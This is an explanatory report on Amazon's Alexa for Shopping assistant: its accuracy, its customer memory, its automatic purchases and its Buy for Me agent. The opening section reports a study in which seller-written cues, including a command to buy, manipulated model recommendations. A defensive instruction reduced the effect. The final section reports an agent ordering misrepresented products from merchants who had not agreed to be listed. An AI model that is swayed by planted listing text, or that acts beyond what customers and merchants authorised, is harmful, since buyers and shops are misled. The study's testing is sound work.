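| Cue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
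|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sales | 86.5 → 62.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
| Prestigious brand | 86.5 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 84.0 |
| Flash sale or low stock | 86.5 → 84.0 | 72.0 → 72.5 | 86.0 → 68.0 | 89.5 → 90.0 |
| Command to buy | 86.5 → 40.5 | 92.5 → 97.0 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 88.0 |

The sales claim lowered accuracy most consistently, by at least 18.5 percentage points for every model. The command greatly lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its successor did slightly better with the command than without it. Newer models may therefore resist crude manipulation but still be misled by a claim that sounds like ordinary sales talk.

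Small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without any cue ranged from 72 to 94 percent across the shopping tests, although the task was supposed to be the same. The study also reports that the model's accuracy fell 24.5 points after the sales claim, but the two accuracies differ by 28.5 points. Still, random variation is unlikely to explain a large drop in all four models.

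The popular product didn't fully provide what the customer had said they wanted. Its high sales would be reasonable to consider if the products were otherwise equal, since a product that many people buy is often decent.

Tang and colleagues deliberately made the choices close. In a similar test with job applicants, they had GPT-4o choose between candidates scored on three criteria. A command to hire someone else lowered the model's accuracy by 23.5 points when the best candidate led by one criterion, but had no effect when the lead was two. A sales claim is therefore unlikely to make a model recommend the wrong kind of product. It could matter more for phone chargers or toilet paper, where dozens of products are nearly the same.

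It also helped to instruct GPT-4o to watch for such cues and judge products on quality, which reduced the drop caused by the sales claim from 19.5 points to 8.5. Customers have no way of knowing whether Amazon gives its assistant a similar instruction.

It is unclear how far these results apply to Amazon. The table includes none of the models that Amazon has named as part of Rufus. Amazon's software also narrows a very large catalogue before a language model writes anything, whereas the models in the study started with five products. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of recommendations from popular chatbots, notes that the advice a consumer gets may depend on how a company designs its assistant as well as on the information available. Still, Amazon's assistant reads listings written by sellers, who have an incentive to find out which phrases get their products recommended.

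### Accuracy since the launch

In a study published in July 2026, Columbia University researchers examined sellers' "Made in USA" labels. They found that Amazon's and Walmart's AI assistants could often detect false labels, but that the companies were not using this ability to crack down on the listings, as Weaver reported in *Study accuses Amazon, Walmart of deceiving shoppers* (2026). Scripps News' *Report shows Amazon, Walmart shopping bots avoid data on products* (2026) emphasised another finding, that the assistants largely avoided the subject of American-made products or replied that they could not access the data.

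The two results are compatible if an assistant can assess a particular listing when asked but will not search for products by country of origin. In that case, a customer who wants an American-made frying pan would have to ask about one pan at a time. Leong (2026), in *Amazon And Walmart AI Ignore 'Made In USA' Retail Fraud, Study Claims*, went further, writing that both retailers "actively choose" not to warn shoppers. A chatbot's replies can't establish that, because Amazon may never have connected the assistant to the systems it uses to check listings, which would be negligent but not a decision to stay silent.

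The only overall accuracy figure comes from Amazon, which gave it in response to a leak. On November 13, 2026, Reuters published an internal Amazon document about another project. According to Le Recul, the document said that many of Rufus's answers were wrong or incomplete and that customers lacked the expertise to notice. Amazon replied that the document was a draft with outdated usage figures, and that its own data showed the assistant was about 97 percent accurate worldwide.

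Both statements could be true. An assistant that is 97 percent accurate would still get three in every hundred answers wrong, which is a lot for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The average may also hide large differences between types of question. If Amazon counts order inquiries such as the one about AA batteries, which should be easy to get right, the figure for skincare advice could be well below 97 percent. The figure also depends on whether Amazon counts incomplete answers as accurate and on who grades them.

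Le Recul also checked Amazon's claim that the assistant helps French customers find good products "au meilleur prix" (at the best price). On November 28, the day after Black Friday, it compared Amazon's prices for five products with those of other shops, but it did not test the assistant's answers. Two of the products were cheaper elsewhere, two cost the same, and one was clearly cheaper at Amazon. Amazon had charged less for four of the five at some point in the previous year.

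Five products are too few to judge Amazon's prices in general. More importantly, the French assistant compares only Amazon's own offers, so it could not have shown customers the two better deals. The US version shows goods from other retailers, but Amazon describes these as products it does not currently sell, so the assistant would not show a competitor's lower price for the same item. The US version's custom guides may be an exception, since Amazon says they compare prices across the web.

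The assistant's price history was more useful. Amazon had calculated the advertised Black Friday discounts on three of its own devices, the Echo Dot, the Kindle Paperwhite and the Fire TV Stick 4K Plus, from each device's highest recorded price. Customers who asked the assistant for a year of prices could see that the usual saving was smaller.

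## What the assistant remembers about a customer

Many of the assistant's answers depend on who is asking. Amazon says its recommendations draw on a customer's purchases, searches, products saved to Lists, reviews and conversations with Alexa for Shopping. The May announcement also lists browsing in Amazon's store and conversations with Alexa on an Echo, a Fire tablet, Fire TV, the Alexa app or Alexa.com. Customers can also tell the assistant about their family, pets, interests and dietary restrictions.

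Amazon has published examples of how the assistant uses this information.

| Source | What Amazon knows | What the assistant suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | The customer regularly buys non-dairy milk | Other non-dairy groceries |
| Lists | The customer saved gardening tools or seeds | Soil products and companion plants |
| Chat in the store | A cat named Benson has favourite foods | Treats in those flavours |
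| Chat on an Echo Show | A sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours | Flour and fermentation tools |
| Request to an Echo | A nephew turns five on July 29 | Gifts for his age that will arrive in time |

Rufus could probably have remembered the milk and the cat, but not the sourdough starter, because the customer mentioned it to an Echo Show in a conversation that may not have been about shopping.

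Information also flows from the store to Alexa. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Alexa can base recommendations on a customer's orders, the songs they play on Amazon Music and the topics they have discussed. Alexa+ may also pass details from earlier conversations to skills, which are add-on services made by outside developers. In Amazon's example, Alexa+ passes a music skill the information that the customer has been discussing snorkelling gear and beaches, so that the skill can put together a holiday playlist. The FAQs also state that Amazon does not share personal information with skill developers by default, so either Amazon does not count a customer's holiday plans as personal information or Alexa+ is an exception to the rule.

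PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for online marketers, noted that a brand someone mentions to an Echo may appear among the recommendations in the shopping app days later. The saved details may affect ordinary search results too. In April 2026, a LinkedIn user named Hung posted screenshots of a page where Amazon invited customers to describe their style, hobbies, family and pets. According to PPC Land, Hung concluded that two people who search for "storage bins" will get different products if one of them has told Rufus about themselves. The screenshots are good evidence of what Amazon asks for, but not of how much the answers change the results.

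### A dishwasher with an error code

In one example from Amazon's announcement, a customer uses Alexa+ on an Echo Show to research the best detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher. Later, the dishwasher stops working, and the customer types "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher" into the shopping app's search bar, without naming the brand. The assistant replies that the code means a drying problem on this dishwasher and suggests some things to try before calling a technician. Resetting the machine fixes the problem.

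Amazon stored the fact that this customer has a Bosch dishwasher. The customer had mentioned it in a question about detergent but had not asked Alexa to remember it. Amazon has not explained whether its software wrote a separate note about the dishwasher or searched the old conversation when the new question came in.

A customer would expect the second answer only if they knew that the store's search bar and the Echo Show in the kitchen share a memory, and that a question about one product can leave a record of another product they own. Amazon explains the shared memory on its help page. The record is harder to anticipate, because people don't usually think that asking about detergent tells a shop what is in their kitchen.

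The example works because the remembered fact is right. If the customer had researched pods for a parent's Bosch but had a different brand at home, the assistant might explain the code for the wrong machine. The customer could catch the mistake if the answer named the brand. The assistant could prevent it by first asking "Is this the Bosch?" That would take only a few seconds, which is about how much time the memory saves here.

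### The About You page

Customers can ask the assistant "What do you know about me?" or open a page called About You. Amazon introduced the page in May, according to *Amazon has an uncomfortably personal profile on you* (Arntz, 2026), an article for the security company Malwarebytes. The page sorts what Amazon has recorded into categories such as "Home and Family" and "Brands". To remove an entry, the customer opens its category, selects "Remove" and confirms, without having to give a reason.

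Amazon tells customers on a computer to click their name at the top of the store and then About You. Arntz gives a longer route, through the account page to "Your Shopping preferences" and then to the "Manage your information" link at the bottom.

Few people seem to have known about the page until October 2026, when an American customer found hers. It recorded that she probably owned a Shark vacuum cleaner, had prepared a second birthday party themed on the children's series *Bluey*, and "has flat buttocks". She thought the remark about her buttocks might have come from her buying leggings designed to accentuate them. Her post about it drew more than 1.5 million views within hours, according to *לה יש ישבן שטוח, לו יש רגליים רזות* (אדלסון, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. Others then looked up their own pages and found entries stating that they had no friends, could not keep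 real plants alive or had a husband with thin legs.

Amazon probably could not have learned about a husband's legs from purchases alone. But people do mention such things in reviews of trousers, and Amazon lists reviews among its sources. Some of the strangest entries may therefore be remarks that customers made themselves and forgot, which Amazon's software turned into general facts about them. The posts also don't show how common such entries are, since people share the embarrassing ones and not ordinary ones, such as those about vacuum cleaners.

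Gifts are a more ordinary source of error. When the radio host Kim Komando checked her page, its only entry listed her as a follower of the USC Trojans, a university's sports teams. She had graduated from a different university and bought Trojans merchandise for her son (Komando, 2026, *Amazon keeps a secret list of guesses about you*). A wrong entry like hers is easy to remove, but Amazon does not say in its article on About You whether the next gift could bring it back.

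Arntz found no way to opt out of the profile entirely. However, Amazon (2026), in a report on customer profiling apparently written for the European Union, states that the "Recommendation Preferences" setting lets customers opt out of all inferences used to recommend products. It is unclear whether Americans can use this setting, or whether it covers what the assistant remembers from conversations.

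### What deletion leaves behind

About You contains the conclusions Amazon has drawn about a customer. The conversations are on another page, Review Alexa History, where customers can play back their recordings and read transcripts, typed questions and Alexa's replies. They can delete these one chat at a time or have Amazon delete them automatically. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* and the longer FAQs explain what each choice removes.

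| Customer's choice | What Amazon deletes | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | Recordings, transcripts and typed requests | Facts the customer shared, products they searched for and actions Alexa took |
| Delete chats automatically after 3 or 18 months | The same, counting from the last request in each chat | The same |
| Save no voice recordings | Each recording, after processing the request | Transcripts and typed requests for another 30 days |
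| Delete a file shared with Alexa+ | The file | Text from the file, or a summary of it |
| Delete a chat after giving feedback on it | The customer's copy of the chat | A copy of the text and other information related to the feedback |

In the dishwasher example, deleting the conversation about detergent pods may not remove the Bosch from the assistant's memory. Amazon says it keeps such information to remember customers' preferences and what they have shared. A customer who wants to remove the dishwasher from memory may therefore also need to look for it in About You, or ask the assistant what information it has.

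Deletion can also take a while, and Amazon gives no deadline. Until deletion is complete, Amazon may continue to use the information to personalise answers. Amazon suggests saying "Alexa, delete everything I said today" as a quick method, but warns in its terms that Alexa may misunderstand spoken deletion requests. When customers speak questions into the shopping app, Amazon deletes the recordings automatically but keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them.

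### People who share a home

According to Amazon's help page, the assistant keeps separate context for each profile and uses the profile that is logged in. That should work well on a phone, which usually has one user. But an Echo in the kitchen picks up the voices of everyone in the home, so it needs some way to tell them apart.

Alexa identifies who is speaking mainly by voice ID, a model of how a person's voice sounds, which Amazon builds from recordings. Echo devices with a camera can also recognise faces. Customers who choose not to save any voice recordings lose their voice ID, so the most private setting for recordings makes it harder for Alexa to tell family members apart. A housemate's question about detergent might then end up in the wrong person's memory, although Amazon doesn't specify in its terms what happens to requests from a voice that Alexa can't identify.

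Alexa may also record remarks not addressed to it. When a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people ask a second question without first saying "Alexa". Amazon acknowledges that the device may treat a comment to someone else in the room as a follow-up question. A light or other signal on the device shows when it is recording, and customers can turn the mode off.

Anything one person asks Alexa+ to remember may be available to everyone who uses the household's devices. This is harmless for a nephew's birthday but less so for a medical diet or a surprise gift. In the laptop example from Amazon's announcement, an Echo at home announces that the price has dropped, and the student the laptop is for could overhear it and learn about the present.

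### Use in advertising and training

Amazon chooses some of the ads customers get based on what they ask Alexa. Someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels may later see or hear ads for cleaning products. Customers can turn off these interest-based ads, but they will still get other ads and personalised recommendations. The setting covers ads on Alexa but not ads in other Amazon apps and services, such as Fire TV, even when customers operate those services through Alexa. Amazon's terms do not make clear whether the setting covers ads in the shopping app's assistant.

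Amazon also uses conversations to help train its models. People review what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample" of these conversations, for example to check whether Alexa confused Austin with Boston in a question about the weather. Reviewers may also judge whether an answer was "properly personalized", which would be difficult without some of the customer's personal details. Amazon may also use customers' shopping conversations with Alexa to improve its product search.

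Customers can restrict Amazon's use of their voice recordings to improve its services. Amazon mentions no such setting for typed requests in its explanation of training, though these are presumably most of what customers send from the shopping app. Deleting a conversation does not undo past training, since Amazon may keep using a model after deleting the model's training data.

### Objections and Amazon's answers

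Arntz objects less to the records than to the conclusions Amazon draws from them. To deliver leggings or accept a return, a shop has to know that a customer bought them, but it doesn't need to form a view about the customer's body. The purchase may also have been a gift, and a search may have been idle curiosity. Arntz is glad that people can now see and remove entries, but argues that "customers shouldn't have to correct a profile they never deliberately filled out". He would prefer a setting that lets them refuse personal inferences from the start.

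Amazon replies, in effect, that this is not new. It has personalised its store for years, beginning with book recommendations, and About You puts into one place what customers used to manage through separate settings. It also argues that details from someone's shopping history are especially useful because they "come directly from your choices". The customer did choose the leggings, but the detail about buttocks was a guess. Amazon has a stronger case for the page itself, since a recommendation system that never put its guesses into words could have drawn the same conclusion about the leggings and left the customer with no entry to remove.

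Another objection is to how much Amazon can learn by combining its records. PPC Land wrote that the merger gives Amazon a more complete customer profile to use commercially. Before May, an Echo conversation about detergent and an order for detergent belonged to separate products. The Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Hub*, a privacy review of one of Amazon's smart-home devices, raised a related concern about how many companies might receive customers' data, including firms that help Amazon with marketing or data analysis, skill developers and businesses that Amazon buys. The review discusses Alexa and Amazon in general, not the shopping assistant.

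Speakers on TWiT, a technology podcast network, discussed the worry that Amazon might protect its margins by not mentioning cheaper offers to customers who tell Alexa their maximum price. A customer who sets a price alert does give Amazon that price. Nobody appears to have published evidence that Amazon uses it this way, and customers can check the price history to see whether a product was recently cheaper.

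Echo devices are designed to send audio only after they detect the wake word, except in modes such as Follow Up, and customers can press a button on the device to cut power to the microphones. If customers have sensitive information they don't want Amazon to use, Amazon advises on its help page, "do not share it with Alexa." This advice works for a medical diagnosis, which people recognise as private, but is less helpful for facts that Amazon infers, because customers would have to guess in advance what their questions and purchases might reveal.

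No regulator or independent research group appears to have published an investigation of what Alexa for Shopping remembers, how accurate its stored facts are or whether deleted facts stay deleted. The outside tests since May have examined its answers and the products it recommends.

### Earlier disputes over Alexa recordings

Amazon's current terms on human review and deletion follow several years of disputes. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had teams around the world listening to a small sample of customers' Alexa recordings, which it had not explicitly disclosed. Amazon now describes the human review in its terms. It also later introduced automatic deletion after three or 18 months, according to ThePrint. Customers previously had to delete their recordings manually.

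In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking the federal law on children's online privacy. They alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and that, when parents asked it to delete them, it failed to remove all the transcripts. The recordings were commercially valuable because they could help Amazon train Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case. The settlement also required it to delete inactive child profiles and barred it from using children's voice data to improve its products after a parent had asked for the data to be deleted.

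Some of the current terms deal with the same problems. Amazon now lists transcripts among the data it deletes, and it removes child profiles after 18 months without activity unless the parent opts out, but it still trains models on children's requests. Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure* (2026) describes the parental consent that the law requires when Amazon knows a child is using a service, for example through a child profile. On a shared Echo, Amazon may not know. If Alexa fails to recognise a child's voice, it does not apply the parental controls, and a six-year-old's questions about toys could plausibly end up in a parent's shopping profile.

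The most recent dispute was about whether recordings should leave the home. Until March 28, 2025, US owners of certain Echo models could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device convert their speech to text and send only the text to Amazon. Amazon ended the option as it prepared to release Alexa+, saying that its new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. Customers can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but the recordings go to its servers first. Some Echo devices can switch on a light without an internet connection, but they send Amazon the recording once they are back online.

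## Automatic purchases and account tasks in Amazon's own store

Alexa for Shopping can watch a price, fill a cart or place an order, and the customer chooses how much of this to delegate. The table lists the main features in order of how much they leave to the assistant, from least to most.

| Feature | What triggers it | What the assistant does | What the customer still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price history | A tap or a question | Shows past prices | Decides and buys |
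| Price or deal alert | A price reaches the target, or a new deal matches | Sends a notification | Decides and buys |
| Cart building | A request | Adds goods to the cart | Reviews and checks out |
| Scheduled Action | A date, a condition or both | Sends a notification or adds goods to the cart | Reviews and checks out |
| Auto Buy | A price reaches the target | Places the order | Nothing, except to cancel |

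### Price history and alerts

Customers can open the price history from a link next to a product's price, or ask the assistant something like "Was it cheaper last Black Friday?" Amazon said in November that more than 100 million customers worldwide had used price history in 2026. The history helps customers choose a target price for an alert. If headphones have not sold for less than $90 in a year, an alert at $60 will probably never go off.

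To set a price alert, the customer opens the product's page and gives the assistant a target price. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, a guide to the feature under its old name, Rufus showed the current price and the lowest one of the past 30 days, prompted the customer for a target and displayed a summary to approve. It then checked the price every 30 minutes. The customer also had to turn on the app's notifications to see the alert.

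A deal alert covers a type of product instead of a single item. According to Amazon, someone who asks for deals on noise-canceling headphones gets daily updates when there are new matches. A newer feature, Update Me When, checks Amazon and the wider web for news such as an author's next book.

How long an alert lasts may depend on where the customer sets it. Deal notifications, which go to the customer's Alexa devices, last 30 days, according to Amazon's help page on finding deals with Alexa. Price alerts in the shopping app lasted six months by default in early 2026.

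### Filling a cart

When a customer asks Alexa to "add my regular dog treats", the assistant searches their past orders and puts the treats in the cart. "Reorder everything we used to make pumpkin pie", an example from Amazon's guide, also requires the assistant to work out which groceries went into the pie. If something is unavailable, it suggests an alternative. The customer can remove a wrong item before paying, though this is easier to forget when the cart holds many items.

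Ordering by voice works similarly. According to Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa*, saying "Order" and a product's name adds a selection to the cart, and the customer then follows prompts to place the order. Some products still require the app or the website.

### The sunscreen instruction

A Scheduled Action lets the assistant add products to a customer's cart later. In the example from Amazon's announcement, the assistant adds sunscreen only if it costs $10 or less and the customer hasn't bought it in the past two months.

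In this example, the customer last bought the sunscreen on May 20 and creates the Scheduled Action on June 1. Two months after the last purchase is July 20. The prices below are invented. The last column shows the result if the customer had set up Auto Buy at $10 instead.

| Date | Price | $10 or less? | Two months since last purchase? | Scheduled Action | Auto Buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 10 | $13.00 | No | No | Nothing | Nothing |
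| June 24 | $9.50 | Yes | No | Nothing | Orders one |
| July 25 | $12.00 | No | Yes | Nothing | Nothing more |
| August 3 | $10.00 | Yes | Yes | Adds one to the cart | Nothing more |

On August 3, the sunscreen is in the cart, but the customer hasn't paid for it. Amazon says the customer only has to "review and check out", but adding an item to the cart doesn't lock in its price. If the sunscreen goes back up to $13 on August 5 and the customer checks out on August 6, it costs $13. Auto Buy would have ordered at the low price in June, but it would also have sent a new bottle five weeks after the last one, because price is its only trigger.

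Amazon has not explained how it handles several cases the instruction doesn't cover. The customer may have bought a larger bottle of the same sunscreen in July, or bought one at a pharmacy, which Amazon would not know about. A recurring action might also add a second bottle if the first is still in the cart a week later and both conditions still hold. The review before checkout makes these cases fairly harmless.

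Customers can also use Scheduled Actions to let the assistant choose products. If a customer asks for a monthly supply of healthy children's snacks, the assistant researches snacks and chooses which ones go in the cart. With Auto Buy, the customer picks the exact product and leaves only the timing and payment to Amazon.

With Subscribe & Save, Amazon's older subscription service, the customer chooses a product, a quantity and a frequency once, and Amazon then charges for and ships each delivery without another checkout. Volvoikar (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop*, thought the extra step in Scheduled Actions might suit people whose subscription deliveries keep arriving when they don't need them.

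### Auto Buy

Amazon introduced Auto Buy in Rufus shortly before Black Friday 2025. According to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, a customer opened the chatbot on a product's page and typed a request such as "Buy these dumbbells for me when the price falls to $25." Rufus asked the customer to confirm the price and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". After that, the customer did not need to stay logged in or approve anything else.

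When the price reached the target, Amazon charged the customer's default payment method and shipped to the default address. Chain Store Age's *Amazon expands capabilities of Rufus AI shopping assistant* reported that the customer received a notification and could cancel for free within 24 hours. If the price did not reach the target within six months, the request expired. Volvoikar found the same 24-hour window in Amazon's Auto Buy FAQ in May 2026, after the name change. Amazon still said in November that it charges the default payment method.

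Volvoikar reported that Auto Buy still required a Prime membership and worked only for goods that ship from Amazon's warehouses. Cobalt_Blue_FF (2026) listed further limits in *Amazon*, a January post on the Slickdeals forum. Each request bought one unit, and a customer could have one active request per product and up to 200 in total. Coupons did not apply. If headphones fell to $75 and their page also offered a $5 coupon, a customer would pay $75 through Auto Buy but could pay $70 by ordering them manually.

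Customers can change or cancel requests under "Your Price Alerts" in the app's account menu, or by telling the assistant "Manage my price alerts". The website had no such page when ConsumerAffairs tried the feature, so people who usually shopped on a computer had to know to look in the app.

### More than 100 account tasks

On October 29, 2026, Amazon announced that the assistant could handle more than 100 everyday tasks for US customers in the app and on the website. Many of these tasks come up after a purchase. Sood (2026) noted in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* that such tasks are simple, but finding the right option in Amazon's app can be a hassle.

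| Area | Example of a request | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring deliveries | "Skip my next Subscribe & Save delivery" | Changes an order |
| Delivery instructions | Leave parcels in a different place | Changes an instruction |
| Lists and registries | "Add all to my baby registry" | Changes a list |
| Refunds | "Where is my refund?" | Looks up information |
| Charges | "I have an unrecognized charge on my account" | Starts an inquiry |
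| Memberships | "When does my Audible subscription renew?" | Looks up information |

Amazon says the assistant can "resolve billing questions". Its published examples are about explaining charges and tracking refunds, not granting a refund that Amazon has not already approved.

Requests that change something carry more risk than requests that look something up. A customer can check a renewal date that the assistant gets wrong, but may not notice that it skipped the wrong delivery until the product runs out. Another sample request, "Change my delivery to every three months", could apply to any of several subscriptions, and a change to the wrong one might go unnoticed for weeks. Amazon has not said which of the 100 tasks require the customer to confirm.

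### When an order goes wrong

The easiest mistake is buying the wrong version of a product. ConsumerAffairs warned that price alerts and Auto Buy apply to the size, colour and configuration selected on the page. If a customer wants a large T-shirt but leaves the page on medium, Auto Buy will order a medium, possibly months later.

A percentage discount can also be ambiguous. If headphones have a list price of $100 but usually sell for $80, "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off" could mean $70 (30 percent below the list price) or $56 (30 percent below the usual price). The customer can catch a misunderstanding at the confirmation step if the assistant displays the target in dollars.

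Other unwanted orders follow the customer's instruction exactly. Modern Retail gave the example of garden tools that a shopper put on watch months earlier and forgot about. Auto Buy could also charge a card that the customer never deliberately chose for it, if it uses the same default setting as Amazon's one-click purchases. According to Amazon's help page *Buy Now Ordering*, Amazon automatically stores the card from a customer's first order as the default for one-click purchases, and the same preference applies to purchases through Alexa.

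Amazon warns on its help page that the assistant makes mistakes, but does not say who pays for them. A customer can cancel an unwanted Auto Buy order for free within a day. After that, the customer has to rely on Amazon's ordinary returns policy, which covers most products for 30 days but excludes some, such as many groceries.

US law adds less protection than shoppers may expect. The federal "cooling-off" rule, which gives buyers three days to cancel, covers sales at home and at temporary locations such as hotel rooms, but not online purchases. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts made by software even when no person reviewed the order. It lets people undo a mistake they made while dealing with a company's software, but only if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the mistake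 promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them.

A customer who confirmed a medium T-shirt by mistake would probably fail that test, because Auto Buy has both a confirmation step and a cancellation window. If the customer confirmed a large and Amazon sent a medium, the fault would be Amazon's. A customer who paid by credit card could also dispute the charge under the Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers goods that a seller did not deliver as agreed. Responsibility is harder to assign when the language model misinterprets a spoken request and the customer approves the summary without reading it, and no US court appears to have decided the question.

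In 2016, a federal judge ruled in an FTC case that Amazon had unlawfully billed parents for purchases their children made inside apps, because a stored card and a child's tap on the screen did not amount to the account holder's informed consent. In 2025, Amazon settled another FTC case, over claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Dollinger (2026), in *Amazon Prime users to receive automatic refunds up to $200*, reported that refunds from the settlement would continue through April 2027. Neither case involved a shopping assistant. Auto Buy's tick box gives Amazon much better evidence of consent than it had for the children's purchases, at least when the person who ticks it owns the account.

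There appear to be no published reports of Auto Buy or a Scheduled Action ordering the wrong thing. That is weak evidence that they work well, since most people would return a wrong item without publicizing the mistake, and Amazon does not publish how many automatic orders customers cancel. The best-known accidental order involved the original Alexa. In January 2017, American news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Texas had ordered a $170 dollhouse by talking to the family's Echo. Customers can now require a spoken code for voice purchases or turn them off, according to Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa*.

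### Saving money and spending without a second thought

Will Haire, who runs a marketing agency for online merchants, told Modern Retail that Auto Buy "feels a bit like handing the casino your credit card", though he also thought an easier checkout would be good for Amazon and its sellers. ConsumerAffairs, by contrast, argued that waiting for a target price turns an impulse purchase into a planned one and gives the shopper a cooling-off period.

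The cooling-off argument is stronger for price alerts than for Auto Buy, because both make the customer wait but only the alert makes the customer decide again afterwards. A second decision is hardly worth the trouble for detergent, which the household will use anyway, but it may stop a customer from buying garden tools after summer is over. Many shoppers seem to want to make that decision themselves. PYMNTS's *Amazon Gives Alexa 96 Hours to Prove AI Can Sell* reported that consumers are more comfortable letting AI recommend and compare products than letting it handle payments.

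Customers saved an average of 20 percent per purchase with Auto Buy, according to PPC Land. The average leaves out requests that never reached their target price, including those from people who waited for months and then paid full price. Both a customer who got $100 headphones for $80 and one who would otherwise have bought no headphones count as saving 20 percent. Volvoikar's view that the feature helps people "spend less on things you were going to buy anyway" is true only of the first customer.

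Some shoppers also suspect that their target prices will be used against them. Doctor of Credit's *Amazon Launches Auto Buy Feature* raised the concern that sellers could lower a price gradually until it triggered the requests with the highest targets. If one customer has set a target of $40 and another $35, a seller that would have gone straight to $35 could stop at $40 first and earn $5 more from the first customer. Sellers could try this without seeing anyone's target, although there is no published evidence that they do. Auto Buy should not pay more than the target, which limits the customer's loss. One commenter on Slickdeals expected Amazon to lose out instead, because people who set a target stop looking at the product and no longer buy it on impulse when the price comes close.

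## Buy for Me: purchases from other retailers' websites

Buy for Me is an agent that places orders in shops Amazon doesn't run, unlike Auto Buy, which orders from Amazon's own store. It is part of Shop Direct, which shows other retailers' products in Amazon's search results and in the assistant's answers when Amazon doesn't sell them. Amazon started linking to outside shops in February 2025, as the trade publication CX Dive (2025) reported, and began testing Buy for Me with some US app users that April. Shop Direct has since opened to all US customers. According to Schock's *Amazon Shop Direct* (2026), it was not available in Germany or elsewhere in the European Union as of early November 2026, and Amazon had given no date for a launch there.

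Each outside product carries a "Shop Direct" label and the name of its seller. A customer who taps the Shop Direct button gets a notice that they are leaving Amazon and then buys on the retailer's site. Some products also have a Buy for Me button, which lets customers buy them without visiting the other site.

### An order for a stress ball

In December 2025, an Amazon customer ordered what they thought was a softball-sized stress ball from Hitchcock Paper Co, a stationery business in northern Virginia. Its owner, Sarah Burzio, did not sell on Amazon. She described the order to Bloomberg, whose article The Star reprinted in full as *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026).

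Amazon has explained how a Buy for Me order works:

1. The customer taps the product and reads a page about it in Amazon's app. Amazon takes the description, picture and price from the shop's website, but may change them for display.
2. The customer taps Buy for Me. On an Amazon checkout page, they confirm the delivery address, taxes, shipping fee and payment method.
3. Amazon's agent opens the shop's website and goes through its checkout, where it enters the customer's name, address and payment details. It also gives an email address that Amazon creates for that order alone.
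4. The agent places the order. The shop's confirmation goes to the new email address, and Amazon forwards it to the customer, who can track the order in a separate tab of the app.

Every shop's checkout is different, so a fixed script would often fail. According to Fortune (2025), shopping agents handle this with models that can interpret a web page and click through its menus. Amazon said at the launch that Buy for Me used its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude for this.

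Burzio received an order for a smaller ball, the only size she carried, and shipped it. Amazon's listing had apparently given the wrong impression of the product in the first step. The customer's confirmation in the second step was little protection because the customer was looking at Amazon's listing rather than the shop's.

The shop is responsible for delivery, returns, exchanges and customer service. This applies even when Amazon caused the error, according to Retail Gazette's *Amazon accused of listing goods from other websites without consent* (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* investigation. Burzio's customers demanded refunds from her for Christmas gifts that were not what they had ordered. When she called Amazon for help, a representative asked for her seller account number. She had never had one, so the representative suggested opening an account and paying $39 a month for seller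 support.

Shops can email the customer and receive replies through the address that Amazon created. But they don't get the customer's own address, and Amazon says its system may hold back repeated promotional messages. A shop that relies on a newsletter to bring people back therefore gets less from a Buy for Me order than from an ordinary one.

### From 65,000 products to tens of millions

Buy for Me covered about 65,000 products when it launched in April 2025. GeekWire reported that it covered more than 500,000 by that November. In March 2026, Amazon put the number at "tens of millions", out of more than 100 million Shop Direct products from over 400,000 merchants. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the selection grew about fortyfold in those four months, during which the retailers' protests took place.

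Amazon's most recent figures, from November 2026, are that tens of millions of customers had discovered hundreds of millions of products from other shops since the launch, Schock reports. The product total may include products that have since disappeared, and it combines products eligible for Buy for Me with those that have only a link. The March figure therefore still seems to be the latest for Buy for Me.

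Amazon has not published how many orders the agent places. Amazon listed the catalogue of Mochi Kids, a children's clothing shop in Salt Lake City with about 4,000 products, and the shop received around 16 orders from the agent in roughly two months.

Amazon took no fee or share of these purchases at launch, according to The Keyword's *Amazon tests ‘Buy for Me’ feature, letting shoppers buy third-party products in-app*, which cites The Verge. A third-party seller in Amazon's store would have paid a commission on the same sale. Amazon can still benefit if customers start every search on its site, even for products it doesn't stock. Modern Retail (2026) described Shop Direct as part of an effort to get customers to do this.

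### How the retailers found out

Angie Chua runs Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in Palm Springs, California. She has avoided selling on Amazon since founding the company in 2016. In late December 2025, she noticed orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Many were for a single cheap item, such as an eraser or a pen. She told The Minnesota Star Tribune that she first suspected fraud, because thieves often test stolen credit cards with small purchases (*Twin Cities small business owners say Amazon’s AI lists their products*, 2026). A friend then told her about Amazon's new programmes, and she found most or all of her catalogue in its store.

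Chua posted a video about it on Instagram on December 28. Other owners searched Amazon for their brands and found them there, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). Amanda Stewart, the founder of Mochi Kids, had for years turned down Amazon's invitations to sell in its store. She had shipped some of the orders before she learned where they came from.

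The owners reported several kinds of error and unwanted listing.

| Shop | What Amazon listed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
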